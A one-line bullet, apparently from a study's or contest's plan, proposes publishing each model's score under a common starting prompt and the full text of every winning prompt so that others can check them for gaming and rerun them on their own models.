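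- Each model's score under the common starting prompt, along with the full text of every winning prompt. Other people can then check the prompts for gaming and run them on models of their own.
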